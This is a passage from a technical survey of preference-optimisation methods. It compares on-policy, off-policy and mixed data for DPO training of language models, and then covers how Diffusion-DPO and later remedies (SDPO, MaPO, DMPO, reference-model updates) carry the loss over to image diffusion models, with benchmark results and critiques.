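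The test's only wrong recommendation came after Zephyr's on-policy round. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but off-policy data added 8.52 points and on-policy data only 5.46. When Sun and colleagues compared the two datasets with AlpacaEval's own method, the on-policy responses won only 46%, so the recommendation can depend on the judge. The test also does not predict whether training will be stable. When they repeated the experiments with the SLiC-HF loss, the test recommended on-policy data for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, and the score collapsed from 28.9 to 12.7.

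### Where theory and experiment disagree

The Zephyr results don't contradict the coverage theorem, because they involve a different comparison. The theorem compares on-policy sampling with sampling from the starting model, while the UltraFeedback responses came from other models. Suppose that in the two-output example 40% of the stored responses are the good output. Then 48% of stored pairs contain both outputs and C is 1.04, compared with 25 for the starting model. Under coverage theory, the stored data would be better for the first round, and the model's own samples would be better once it produces the good output regularly. That order worked best for Zephyr. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Sun and colleagues didn't measure C.

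The shuffling experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the order of the pairs can't matter, so the shuffled data should have worked as well as the online run. The poor results from the finished online policy's responses are also unexpected, because a policy close to the ideal one should have a C close to 1. One likely reason for the mismatch is that training doesn't reach the exact minimum. A neural network takes a limited number of gradient steps, and comparisons between responses it would almost never write may do little to change the ones it does write. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason. The theory requires the source of the data to give every possible response some probability, and in practice it doesn't.

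The choice of reference model may matter as well. Sun and colleagues reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, while the theorem assumes the original reference throughout. Kim and colleagues argue against resetting because each round then applies the full reward again. In the earlier toy case with two responses, the ideal policy at β = 1 chooses the better response with probability 73%, but five perfectly solved rounds with a reset reference would raise this to 99.3%. They saw a mild version of this effect with REBEL, a method that matches reward differences and resets its reference. Its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while a version corrected for the repeated reward was still improving. Nobody has repeated the two-round experiments with a fixed reference, so some of the differences between on-policy and off-policy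 data could come from the resets.

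## Mixing and refreshing samples during training

A developer can train a model on both a stored preference dataset and the model's own responses. The simplest way is to pool the two. Li and Khashabi's SIMPLEMIX takes half its pairs from the stored dataset and half from responses that the starting model wrote, then trains on all of them with the ordinary DPO loss.

Three earlier methods are more elaborate. HyPO, from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), trains on stored pairs and adds a penalty computed from fresh samples. DPO-Mix-P, from *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024), generates pairs from blends of the policy and the reference model. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the stored pairs but gives more weight to those the model is more likely to generate.

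| Method | Source of the pairs | Loss | Generation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLEMIX | Stored dataset or starting model, with equal probability | DPO | None |
| HyPO | Stored dataset | DPO + λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | Responses without labels |
| DPO-Mix-P | Current policy, or blends of policy and reference model | DPO | Pairs with labels |
| WPO | Stored dataset | DPO loss × winner's weight × loser's weight | None |

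### HyPO: fresh samples for the penalty

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the pairs, so it can't stop probability from moving to responses that nobody compared. HyPO penalises this movement directly. At each update, it samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. This requires no judge, because the penalty uses only the probabilities of these responses.

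In the earlier example, policy B had a lower DPO loss than policy A even though it had moved 94% of its probability outside the pair. If we count all the other responses as a single outcome, the KL divergence is 0.04 for policy A and 0.21 for policy B. Policy A therefore has the lower HyPO loss when λ is above about 0.33.

Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and DPO 44.4%, with KL divergences of 49 and 69 respectively. The improvement was similar on the smaller model. On Llama 3 8B, where they trained only the last four layers, HyPO scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval and DPO 28.4. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves a higher win rate on the summaries.

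### DPO-Mix-P: pairs from blended models

The sigmoid in the DPO loss flattens when two responses differ a lot in reward, so errors on such pairs produce small gradients. Shi and colleagues compensate by sampling these pairs more often. They prove that the remaining error after T updates is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), compared with 0.588^T for uniform sampling. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.0000002 and 0.07. But the proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, and neither assumption holds when training language models.

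The practical version draws some pairs entirely from the current policy. For the rest, it draws one response from each of two blends:

one response from a distribution proportional to π_θ^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2)

the other from a distribution proportional to π_θ^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2)

Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses, and training has moved the policy to 80% and 20%. The first blend exaggerates this change, to 89% and 11%, while the second partly reverses it, to 67% and 33%. Drawing one response from each blend gives a pair containing both responses 37% of the time, compared with 32% when drawing both from the policy. However, both models must run during generation, because the method combines their scores for every token.

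On prompts from a safety dataset, the model beat its reference in 80.7% of comparisons after three rounds, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for DPO on the reference model's samples. On a second dataset, its lead over on-policy DPO was 0.9 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored these results, and Shi and colleagues didn't test the models on public benchmarks.

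### WPO: reweighting stored pairs

Zhou and colleagues start by imagining that the current policy writes endless pairs of responses and that they keep only the pairs already in the dataset. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to the probability of its winner times that of its loser. WPO imitates this process by weighting the loss:

L_WPO = −w(y_w) · w(y_l) · log σ(m)

Whole-response probabilities are too small and variable to use as weights, so w is the geometric mean of a factor for each token. This factor is the token's probability divided by the average probability of a token sampled at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens there. In the earlier example with tokens at 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the sum is 0.435, so the most likely token has a factor of 1.38 and the least likely has a factor of 0.11. Training treats the weights as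 constants, so the policy can't reduce its loss simply by making a difficult pair less likely.

The 2025 paper *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that WPO's weights are not a proper off-policy correction, which would divide the current policy's probability of a response by its probability under the model that generated the data. Without this division, responses that the generating model favours can be overcounted, because they appear often in the dataset and each appearance can also receive a high weight. WPO nevertheless consistently outperformed DPO in the paper's experiments.

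In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on UltraFeedback, averaged over five runs, WPO raised Mistral 7B's AlpacaEval score from 20.6 with DPO to 24.4, and Llama 3 8B's from 28.2 to 33.8. Adding the models' own outputs to the training data made a larger difference. DPO then scored 37.9 with Mistral and 44.2 with Llama, and WPO scored 42.0 and 45.8.

### SIMPLEMIX against its rivals

Li and Khashabi isolate the effect of the data's source unusually well, because they label the stored and new responses with the same reward model and use the same β, learning rate and number of pairs in every run. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with only supervised fine-tuning.

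They had GPT-4o mini sort AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories to see which tasks benefit from each source. With Llama, on-policy DPO scored 5.72 points higher than off-policy DPO in mathematics and 7.02 points higher in coding, but 2.85 points lower in creative writing and 3.29 points lower in personal recommendations. Differences in response length didn't explain the pattern. However, each category contains only a fraction of the prompts. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 28% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the two lower scores in particular could be due to chance.

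Li and Khashabi then compared SIMPLEMIX with competing methods on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Each table cell gives the UltraFeedback result, then the HelpSteer2 result. The average covers eight tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

| Method | Tulu: AlpacaEval | Tulu: average | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5 | 59.7 | 24.4 | 60.9 |
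| Off-policy DPO | 14.2 / 14.7 | 60.0 / 59.9 | 27.9 / 24.8 | 61.7 / 61.5 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.2 / 15.3 | 59.7 / 60.2 | 27.3 / 25.1 | 62.1 / 61.8 |
| HyPO | 18.1 / 18.2 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 27.9 / 27.2 | 62.0 / 61.7 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3 / 17.8 | 60.7 / 60.0 | 27.8 / 27.1 | 61.6 / 61.5 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.6 / 21.1 | 61.1 / 61.2 | 29.4 / 29.1 | 63.1 / 62.1 |

SIMPLEMIX has the best score in every column on both datasets, and it needs no generation once training starts. But the paper's headline figures overstate its advantage, because the average AlpacaEval gains of 6.03 points over single-source DPO and 3.05 over the other hybrids match the Tulu results alone. For Llama, the gains are 3.00 and 1.78. Li and Khashabi's summary of the methods also omits a logarithm from HyPO's penalty and leaves out the pairs that DPO-Mix-P draws entirely from the current policy, so they may not have tested the original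 versions of these two methods.

They also varied the proportions while holding the total number of pairs constant. An even split gave the best AlpacaEval score for both models. This matches earlier work on conventional reinforcement learning, but the two models were the same size and from the same family. If Sun and colleagues are right that a model's needs change during alignment, the best ratio should change too.

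UltraFeedback includes responses from weak models, so Li and Khashabi tested four ways to filter it. They ranked pairs by total reward, probability under the starting model, the reward difference between winner and loser, or how dissimilar the two responses were. Selecting by total reward worked best when they kept 10% to 40% of the pairs. Mixing the best 40% with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved on ordinary SIMPLEMIX.

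Making on-policy responses more varied did not replace the benefit of outside data. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score from 26.9 to 26.2. Asking the model for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4, below the score with no preference training. These responses also had much lower rewards than the SIMPLEMIX data, so the test shows that diversity can't make up for poor quality, but gives little evidence about the effect of diversity at equal quality.

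### Mixing across pairs and within a pair

SIMPLEMIX mixes across pairs, so both responses in each pair come from the same source. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested pairing one of the model's own responses with one from outside. They used Tulu 3 8B, a pool of 17 open models and 30,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 70B scored every response from 0 to 9, and each training set had the same distribution of score differences. Averaged over six benchmarks, mixing within pairs scored 1.38 points higher than purely off-policy pairs and 2.56 points higher than purely on-policy pairs.

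Mixing sources across pairs and mixing them within a pair give different training signals, even when both use equal amounts of each source. Mixing across pairs trains a model on which of its own responses is better and which of two outside responses is better, but never compares the model's response with an outside one. Mixing within a pair makes that comparison every time, so it gives a more direct signal about whether the model should move towards the outside source.

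Mixing within pairs can also produce more useful pairs. In the earlier example, the starting model writes the good output 1% of the time and 40% of stored responses are good. With mixing within pairs, 40% of pairs contain both the good and the bad output, compared with 25% with mixing across pairs.

The model may learn to recognise a sample's source instead of its quality. He and colleagues tested this by keeping the equal mix but taking all the winners from one source. The table gives the average over three benchmarks.

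| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 16.9 |
| Either source can win | 29.4 |
| Own response always wins | 23.4 |
| Outside response always wins | 15.9 |

With outside responses as the only winners, training left the model slightly worse than it started, even though the winners had high scores and the losers low ones. A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain why. If winners and losers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

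π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of outside responses contain bullet points, compared with 30% of the model's own, and that bullet points have no effect on quality. If the outside source supplies every winner, the odds of bullet points are 3.5 times as high among winners as among losers. At β = 0.1, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, so the ideal policy multiplies its odds of using bullet points by about 276,000. Real training stops long before that but moves the policy in the same direction. If each source wins half the time, regardless of bullet points, then bullet points are equally common among winners and losers, and the formula doesn't change the policy's odds of using them.

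Pan and colleagues show that DPO essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the winners when the winners are fixed and the losers are newly generated, a setting much like semi-policy training.

Researchers disagree about whether the winner or the loser in a preference pair matters more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is most important for losers, but on-policy losers gave the worst result in He and colleagues' test. Pan and colleagues find that the quality of winners matters most and that the quality of losers often matters little. Until someone tests these claims with the same model and judge, the safest design is to let each source supply both winners and losers.

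### How often to refresh the generator

SIMPLEMIX collects its on-policy responses once, so they gradually become out of date. Lanchantin and colleagues studied how much this matters by varying s, the number of updates between refreshes. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular online reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. GRPO therefore learns from the whole group, while DPO uses one winner and one loser.

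In the table, the first two columns give accuracy on mathematics problems. The others give scores on open-ended prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo's judgement first and GPT-4o's second. (The paper's headings for the open-ended scores are in the wrong order. The arrangement here follows its caption and its other results.)

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
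| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO on mathematics, even with 100 updates between synchronisations (s = 100). On open-ended prompts, it came close on most measures, but with s = 10 it trailed by more than seven points on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. GRPO matched online DPO on mathematics. On open-ended prompts, it scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval with both judges, but had the highest score of any method on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

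The gap between offline DPO and the rest is large, but in mathematics part of it could come from the repeated reward that Kim and colleagues warn about, rather than from the timing of the samples. The semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline run kept the original. The open-ended comparison avoids this problem because the reference model stayed fixed in every run.

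A model also can't learn skills from fresh samples if the reward doesn't measure them. Online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues put chat and mathematics prompts in the same batches, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the AlpacaEval score from GPT-4o was 65.6, slightly above the 62.8 for chat training alone. Training on mathematics first and then chat gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 78.8, but left Math500 accuracy at 33.3%.

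### What made training unstable

In mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes collapsed into very short responses, and reward fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so the preferred responses tended to be shorter, and the policy learned to write short responses as a shortcut. Updating the reference model prevented the collapse, which is a practical reason not to keep it fixed throughout training.

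On chat prompts, responses instead grew longer, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. They found s = 100 too unstable for this task. With only 1,000 chat prompts and batches of 32, the policy would have gone through the whole dataset about three times between synchronisations.

Training on mathematics also made the models' next-token choices much less varied under both DPO and GRPO. Adding a term that rewarded variety didn't reliably prevent this. Only the offline DPO run showed no decline, but that measurement used responses from the unchanged starting model, so it couldn't have detected one.

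Some runs diverged suddenly. The most useful remedy was to increase epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. Adding a fine-tuning term for the winner, as CPO does, didn't help, because the term is meant to stop the winners' probabilities from falling and they were not falling much in these runs.

### A plan for 10,000 prompts

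Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, trains on 64 at a time and samples eight responses to each. A reward model scores every response, and the best and worst form a pair. One pass through the prompts takes 157 updates. The table shows the number of synchronisations after the generator's initial loading, assuming that offline training reuses its pairs on later passes.

| Schedule | Responses, one pass | Judge calls, one pass | Synchronisations, one pass | Responses, three passes | Judge calls, three passes | Synchronisations, three passes |
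|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Semi-online, s = 10 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 15 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 47 |
| Online, s = 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 156 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 470 |

In a single pass, offline, semi-online and online training generate and judge the same number of responses, but they differ in how often the generator needs new weights. Offline training can generate all 80,000 responses in one uninterrupted job. Semi-online training with s = 10 can generate 5,120 at a time, while online training needs new weights after every 512. Over three passes, the semi-online and online schedules require three times as much generation and judging as the offline one.

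Using stored data reduces the number of new responses needed. If existing pairs cover half the prompts, as in SIMPLEMIX, one offline pass needs 40,000 new responses. Scoring the stored responses with the same reward model, as Li and Khashabi did, brings the total number of judge calls to 50,000. Sun and colleagues' test of which data source suits the model would add 4,000 responses and 8,000 comparisons.

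The developer should expect fewer pairs for mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped about half of their mathematics prompts because the responses to each one were either all correct or all incorrect. At that rate, 80,000 responses would yield about 5,000 pairs.

On this evidence, a semi-online run with s = 10 is a reasonable first choice for one pass. It synchronises a tenth as often as online training and came close to its results on most benchmarks. Although s = 100 worked well in the mathematics experiments, it would refresh the generator only once in a run of 157 updates, so nearly two thirds of the training would use responses from the starting model.

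## Carrying the DPO loss over to image diffusion models

DPO depends on output probabilities, which a diffusion model doesn't provide for its images. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) uses denoising errors instead. It shares DPO's best-known fault, which is that the loss can fall while the model gets worse at producing the preferred outputs. Several later methods try to correct this.

### Why an image's probability is out of reach

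Generation follows a path from pure noise, x_T, to the finished image, x₀. At each step the model draws the next version from a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the network's prediction. With c for the prompt, the probability of a whole path is a product:

π(x_T, …, x₀ | c) = p(x_T) · π(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · π(x₀ | x₁, c)

In this respect a path is like a sentence, with denoising steps in place of tokens. However, many paths can end in the same image, and the image's probability is the total over all of them. Because the intermediate images are continuous, this total is an integral over every possible sequence of noisy images, which no one can compute exactly. Lai and colleagues describe another method, which treats generation as solving a differential equation and tracks how the equation stretches or compresses space. This method takes too much computation for routine training,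 and gradients that pass through the whole sampling process can vanish or explode.

### From paths to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO derivation to paths instead of images, so the penalty becomes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over paths. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that this is an upper bound on the divergence between their distributions over finished images, so keeping it small also limits the divergence between those. The closed-form solution carries over, and a path's implicit reward is β log[π_θ(path | c) / π_ref(path | c)], plus a constant that cancels between winner and loser.

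A preference dataset contains only finished images, so an image's reward has to be an average over the paths that could have produced it. If R_w and R_l are these averages for the preferred and rejected images, the loss is −log σ(R_w − R_l). This loss is correct but impractical, because there is no efficient way to sample the paths that end in a given image, the likely paths change whenever the weights do, and both models must evaluate hundreds or thousands of steps per path.

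Training can avoid the long sums by minimising an upper bound on the original loss. The log-ratio of a path is the sum of T log-ratios, one per step. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, by Jensen's inequality. Training can therefore pick one step at random, multiply its contribution by T, and minimise the average of the resulting losses, which is the upper bound. The bound is loose when the rescaled margins differ between steps. If the margin is 2 at one step and −1 at another, the loss at the average margin of 0.5 is 0.47, while the average of the two losses is 0.72.

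The noisy images at step t should come from the policy's own denoising paths, but Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, describe this as approximating the reverse process with the forward one. With this approximation, sampling takes almost no computation, but the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the exact loss.

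Because each step is Gaussian, its log-ratio now reduces to a difference between denoising errors. The final loss is

L = −log σ( s · [(e_l − e_l,ref) − (e_w − e_w,ref)] )

Here e_w and e_l are the policy's denoising errors on the noisy winner and loser, and the terms marked "ref" are the reference model's errors on the same images. The scale factor s combines β, the number of steps T and a noise-level weight that most implementations treat as constant. This is why papers on diffusion models report values of β far above the 0.1 common for language models. Li and colleagues, for example, fold the other factors into β and set it to 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for the larger SDXL, the two open image generators used in most of these experiments.

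### Training on Pick-a-Pic

Each update takes five steps:

1. Take a prompt with its winning and losing images.
2. Draw a random step t and one sample of noise, and add the same noise to both images. Sharing it makes the comparison less random.
3. Have the policy and the frozen reference model predict the noise in both images, which gives four predictions.
4. Compute the four denoising errors and put them into the loss.
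5. Update the policy's weights.

The usual data are the human-rated image pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. After dropping ties, which made up about 12% of the pairs, Li and colleagues had 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. The images came from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on Pick-a-Pic. On PartiPrompts, a public set of test prompts, human raters preferred the fine-tuned model's images in 69% of comparisons with the full SDXL system, which adds a second model to refine the images. This is strong evidence that the method can work, because people judged the images and the comparison was with a larger system.

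### When both errors rise

The loss depends only on how the two errors change relative to each other. Suppose s = 10 and both errors start at 0.20. Compare two possible results of training:

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both errors rise | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Winner's error falls | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

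The policy in the second row has the lowest loss even though it models the winner worse than the reference model does. It is the diffusion version of policy B, the language model whose loss fell even though the winner's probability halved.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the denoising errors on preferred and rejected images while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 updates. The margin between the errors widened as intended, but both errors rose, and with prolonged training the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. Scores from two models that predict human preference rose early in a longer run, then levelled off or fell.

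### Scaling down the loser's gradient

Fu and colleagues' remedy, SDPO, weakens the push against the loser whenever it would harm the winner. Write G_w and G_l for the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights, and λ for a multiplier on the loser's gradient. A small update of size η changes the winner's error by about

−η · (‖G_w‖² − λ · G_w·G_l)

If the dot product G_w·G_l is zero or negative, raising the loser's error doesn't raise the winner's. If it is positive, λ must be at most ‖G_w‖² / (G_w·G_l) to keep the winner's error from rising.

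Computing this limit from the weights raised the time per update from 184 to 314 seconds in their tests. They therefore use the gradients at the network's output, which are just the prediction errors g_w and g_l (predicted noise minus true noise), and reduce the limit by a safety factor:

λ = (1 − μ) · ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l), limited to between 0 and 1

In the example, both errors start at 0.20. If the two error vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their dot product is 0.16 and the ratio is 1.25. With μ = 0.9, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, λ is 0.125, so the loser's gradient has an eighth of its usual strength. With μ = 0.6, the setting for SDXL, λ is 0.5 and the gradient has half its usual strength.

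With μ = 0, λ would reach its upper limit of 1 in this example and nothing would change. When the two errors are similar in size, most of the protection therefore comes from the tuned constant μ rather than the geometry. The guarantee also holds only for small updates and for gradients with respect to the weights, and the version that needs less compute relies on μ to make up for the difference.

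As a control, Fu and colleagues kept λ constant throughout training. On the HPS v2 test prompts, this achieved about two thirds of the adaptive version's improvement. The result suggests that weakening the loser by a fixed amount explains much of the benefit for diffusion models. The MaPPO experiments lacked this kind of comparison.

They also tested several rival methods on the same prompts. HPS and ImageReward are scores from models trained on human preferences. The HPS values here are multiplied by 100. MaPO and DMPO are two other remedies, covered below.

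| Method | SD 1.5: HPS | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: HPS | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.97 | −0.05 | 29.00 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 28.38 | 0.66 | 28.83 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.43 | 0.17 | 29.27 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO + SDPO | 28.27 | 0.62 | 29.38 | 1.03 |
| MaPO | 27.60 | 0.33 | 29.34 | 0.97 |
| DMPO | 27.66 | 0.32 | 29.21 | 1.02 |
| DMPO + SDPO | 28.48 | 0.71 | 29.33 | 1.05 |

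SDPO helps much more on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on SDXL. It added almost nothing to DSPO, a variant that already shifts weight towards the winner during training. Averaged over five scoring models, images from DSPO with SDPO won 52% of comparisons with images from DSPO alone, whereas images from Diffusion-DPO with SDPO won 68% against Diffusion-DPO alone. We would expect this difference if SDPO helps by protecting the winner.

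More surprisingly, plain fine-tuning on the winners, which ignores the losers, clearly beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but scored below the untrained model on SDXL (second row of the table). Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO on the smaller model and lost to it on the larger one. A likely reason is that Pick-a-Pic's winners are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually produces but no better than SDXL's own output, so imitating them helps only the smaller model. A preference method that beats Diffusion-DPO on the smaller model may therefore offer no more than plain fine-tuning does.

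### Updating the reference model

Kang and colleagues instead argue that Diffusion-DPO leaves the model too close to its starting point. They therefore replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy every 16, 32 or 64 updates. Each replacement resets the margin to zero, so every pair's weight in the gradient returns to its initial value.

Without a limit, this caused prediction errors to keep growing and image quality to collapse, fastest when updates were most frequent. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the KL divergence between the reference model and the original model on a few winning images from each batch. They freeze the reference model once the divergence passes a threshold (0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for SDXL). This also limits the build-up of repeated reward that Kim and colleagues warn about.

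The method has a second part. The implicit reward was weakest and least accurate in the early steps of generation, when the image is still mostly noise and its overall structure is forming. Kang and colleagues sample these steps more often and give them more weight. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, with PickScore, another preference model, multiplied by 100:

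| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 |
| Diffusion-DPO with β cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 |
| Diffusion-DPO with five times the learning rate | 19.75 |
| More weight on early steps only | 21.10 |
| Reference updates only | 21.88 |
| Both parts | 21.93 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the reference updates. The rows for β and the learning rate show that these two simpler ways of moving the model further don't work. Averaged over five scoring models, the full method's images won 67% to 70% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO's on three prompt sets, but only 56% to 61% against plain fine-tuning on the preferred images.

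It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with Fu and colleagues' diagnosis. One group gets better images by limiting updates that would make the policy worse on the preferred image, and the other by letting the policy move further from the original model. Both could be right if the problem is more the direction in which training moves the policy than how far it moves, but neither paper compares its method with the other's or combines the two.

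### Dropping the reference model

Margin-aware preference optimisation (MaPO, not to be confused with MaPPO) has no reference model. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, argue that a reference model holds training back when the desired images look very different from what the model now produces, as in a new artistic style. They call this reference mismatch. Their loss adds a bounded preference term to ordinary fine-tuning on the winner:

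L_MaPO = e_w − (1/β) · log σ(φ(e_w) − φ(e_l)), where φ(e) = [e / (exp(e) − 1)]^β

The function φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows, so its values for the winner and loser can never differ by more than 1. Starting from equal errors, widening the gap can reduce the loss by at most 0.38/β, which is 0.038 at β = 10. In the earlier example, the update that raised both errors now increases the loss from 0.269 to 0.284, because the winner's extra error adds more to the loss than the wider gap removes. MaPO therefore protects the winner. But at the β values of 128 to 1,024 that Hong and colleagues compared for one task, the preference term can contribute very little, and training is close to plain fine-tuning.

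That suits tasks where the winners are exactly what the model should imitate. When SDXL is learning to draw a particular dog, for example, the winners are photographs of the dog and the losers are the model's own attempts. MaPO's images scored 89.5 for similarity to the real subject, compared with 84.7 for DreamBooth, a method designed for this purpose. Direct consistency optimisation, which does use a reference model, reached 89.1, so this is weak evidence that the reference model was the obstacle. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO was larger for learning a cartoon style from pairs than for safety or cultural representation, where the mismatch was smaller.

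The evidence is mixed on how MaPO compares with Diffusion-DPO on general preferences. Hong and colleagues report that on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, MaPO matched Diffusion-DPO's PickScore and had a higher aesthetic score, 6.34 against 6.03. When Li and colleagues tested the released models on prompts from the same dataset, MaPO again had a higher aesthetic score but a lower PickScore, 22.13 against 22.56. MaPO has a clearer advantage in training efficiency. Without a reference model, training SDXL took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less memory, and each GPU could hold a batch four times as large.

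### Changing the divergence

Li and colleagues' divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO) starts from the fact that KL divergence isn't symmetric. They show that, under idealised conditions, Diffusion-DPO minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one. The forward divergence heavily penalises a policy that gives low probability to anything the ideal policy favours, so a model too simple to match the ideal exactly spreads its probability over all the good regions and the space between them. The reverse divergence penalises probability where the ideal policy has little, so such a model concentrates on the best region.

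In a small experiment comparing Diffusion-DPO with DMPO, Li and colleagues drew preferred points from two clusters in a plane, in a ratio of 6 to 4, and undesirable points from a third. Diffusion-DPO moved the samples away from the undesirable cluster but spread them fairly evenly. DMPO concentrated them on the larger preferred cluster. One might not always want this, since the smaller cluster contained 40% of the preferred data.

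For a pair with margin u, the DMPO loss is

σ(u) · log[σ(u) / (1 − α)] + σ(−u) · log[σ(−u) / α]

The loss reaches its minimum at u = log[(1 − α)/α], which is about 4.6 at their usual setting of α = 0.01. The margin therefore has a finite target, as in IPO, but the loss still depends only on the margin. In the earlier example, the update that raised both errors would reduce the loss from 1.61 to 0.82. Fu and colleagues observed the winner's error drifting upwards under DMPO, and their safeguard improved DMPO about as much as it improved Diffusion-DPO.

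It is uncertain how much DMPO gains by itself. On the HPS v2 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues report a PickScore of 21.95, compared with 21.33 for Diffusion-DPO. Fu and colleagues, who had to write their own version, got 21.31 for both. The two groups report learning rates that differ by a factor of 1,000, which may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues' results also show smaller gains on stronger models. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO's lead was 0.59 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 0.08 with SDXL and 0.13 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In their study using 100 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.5, human raters preferred DMPO to every baseline.

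### Generating the pairs online

All these methods can learn from a fixed dataset, but the pairs can also come from the model being trained. In D3PO, which appeared at about the same time as Diffusion-DPO, people compare images that the current model has just generated. D3PO then applies the DPO loss to the denoising steps that produced each image. This avoids the forward-noising approximation but requires storing and training on whole denoising paths.

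A cheaper recipe keeps only the finished images. VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), the guide to an open-source training library, sets it out for Qwen-Image, a recent image generator:

1. Generate 16 images for each prompt with the current policy, using 35 denoising steps.
2. Score every image. In the example, a vision-language model checks how accurately the image reproduces the text that the prompt asked for.
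3. Take the highest-scoring image as the winner and the lowest as the loser.
4. Add the same noise to both at the same random step, and apply the Diffusion-DPO loss.

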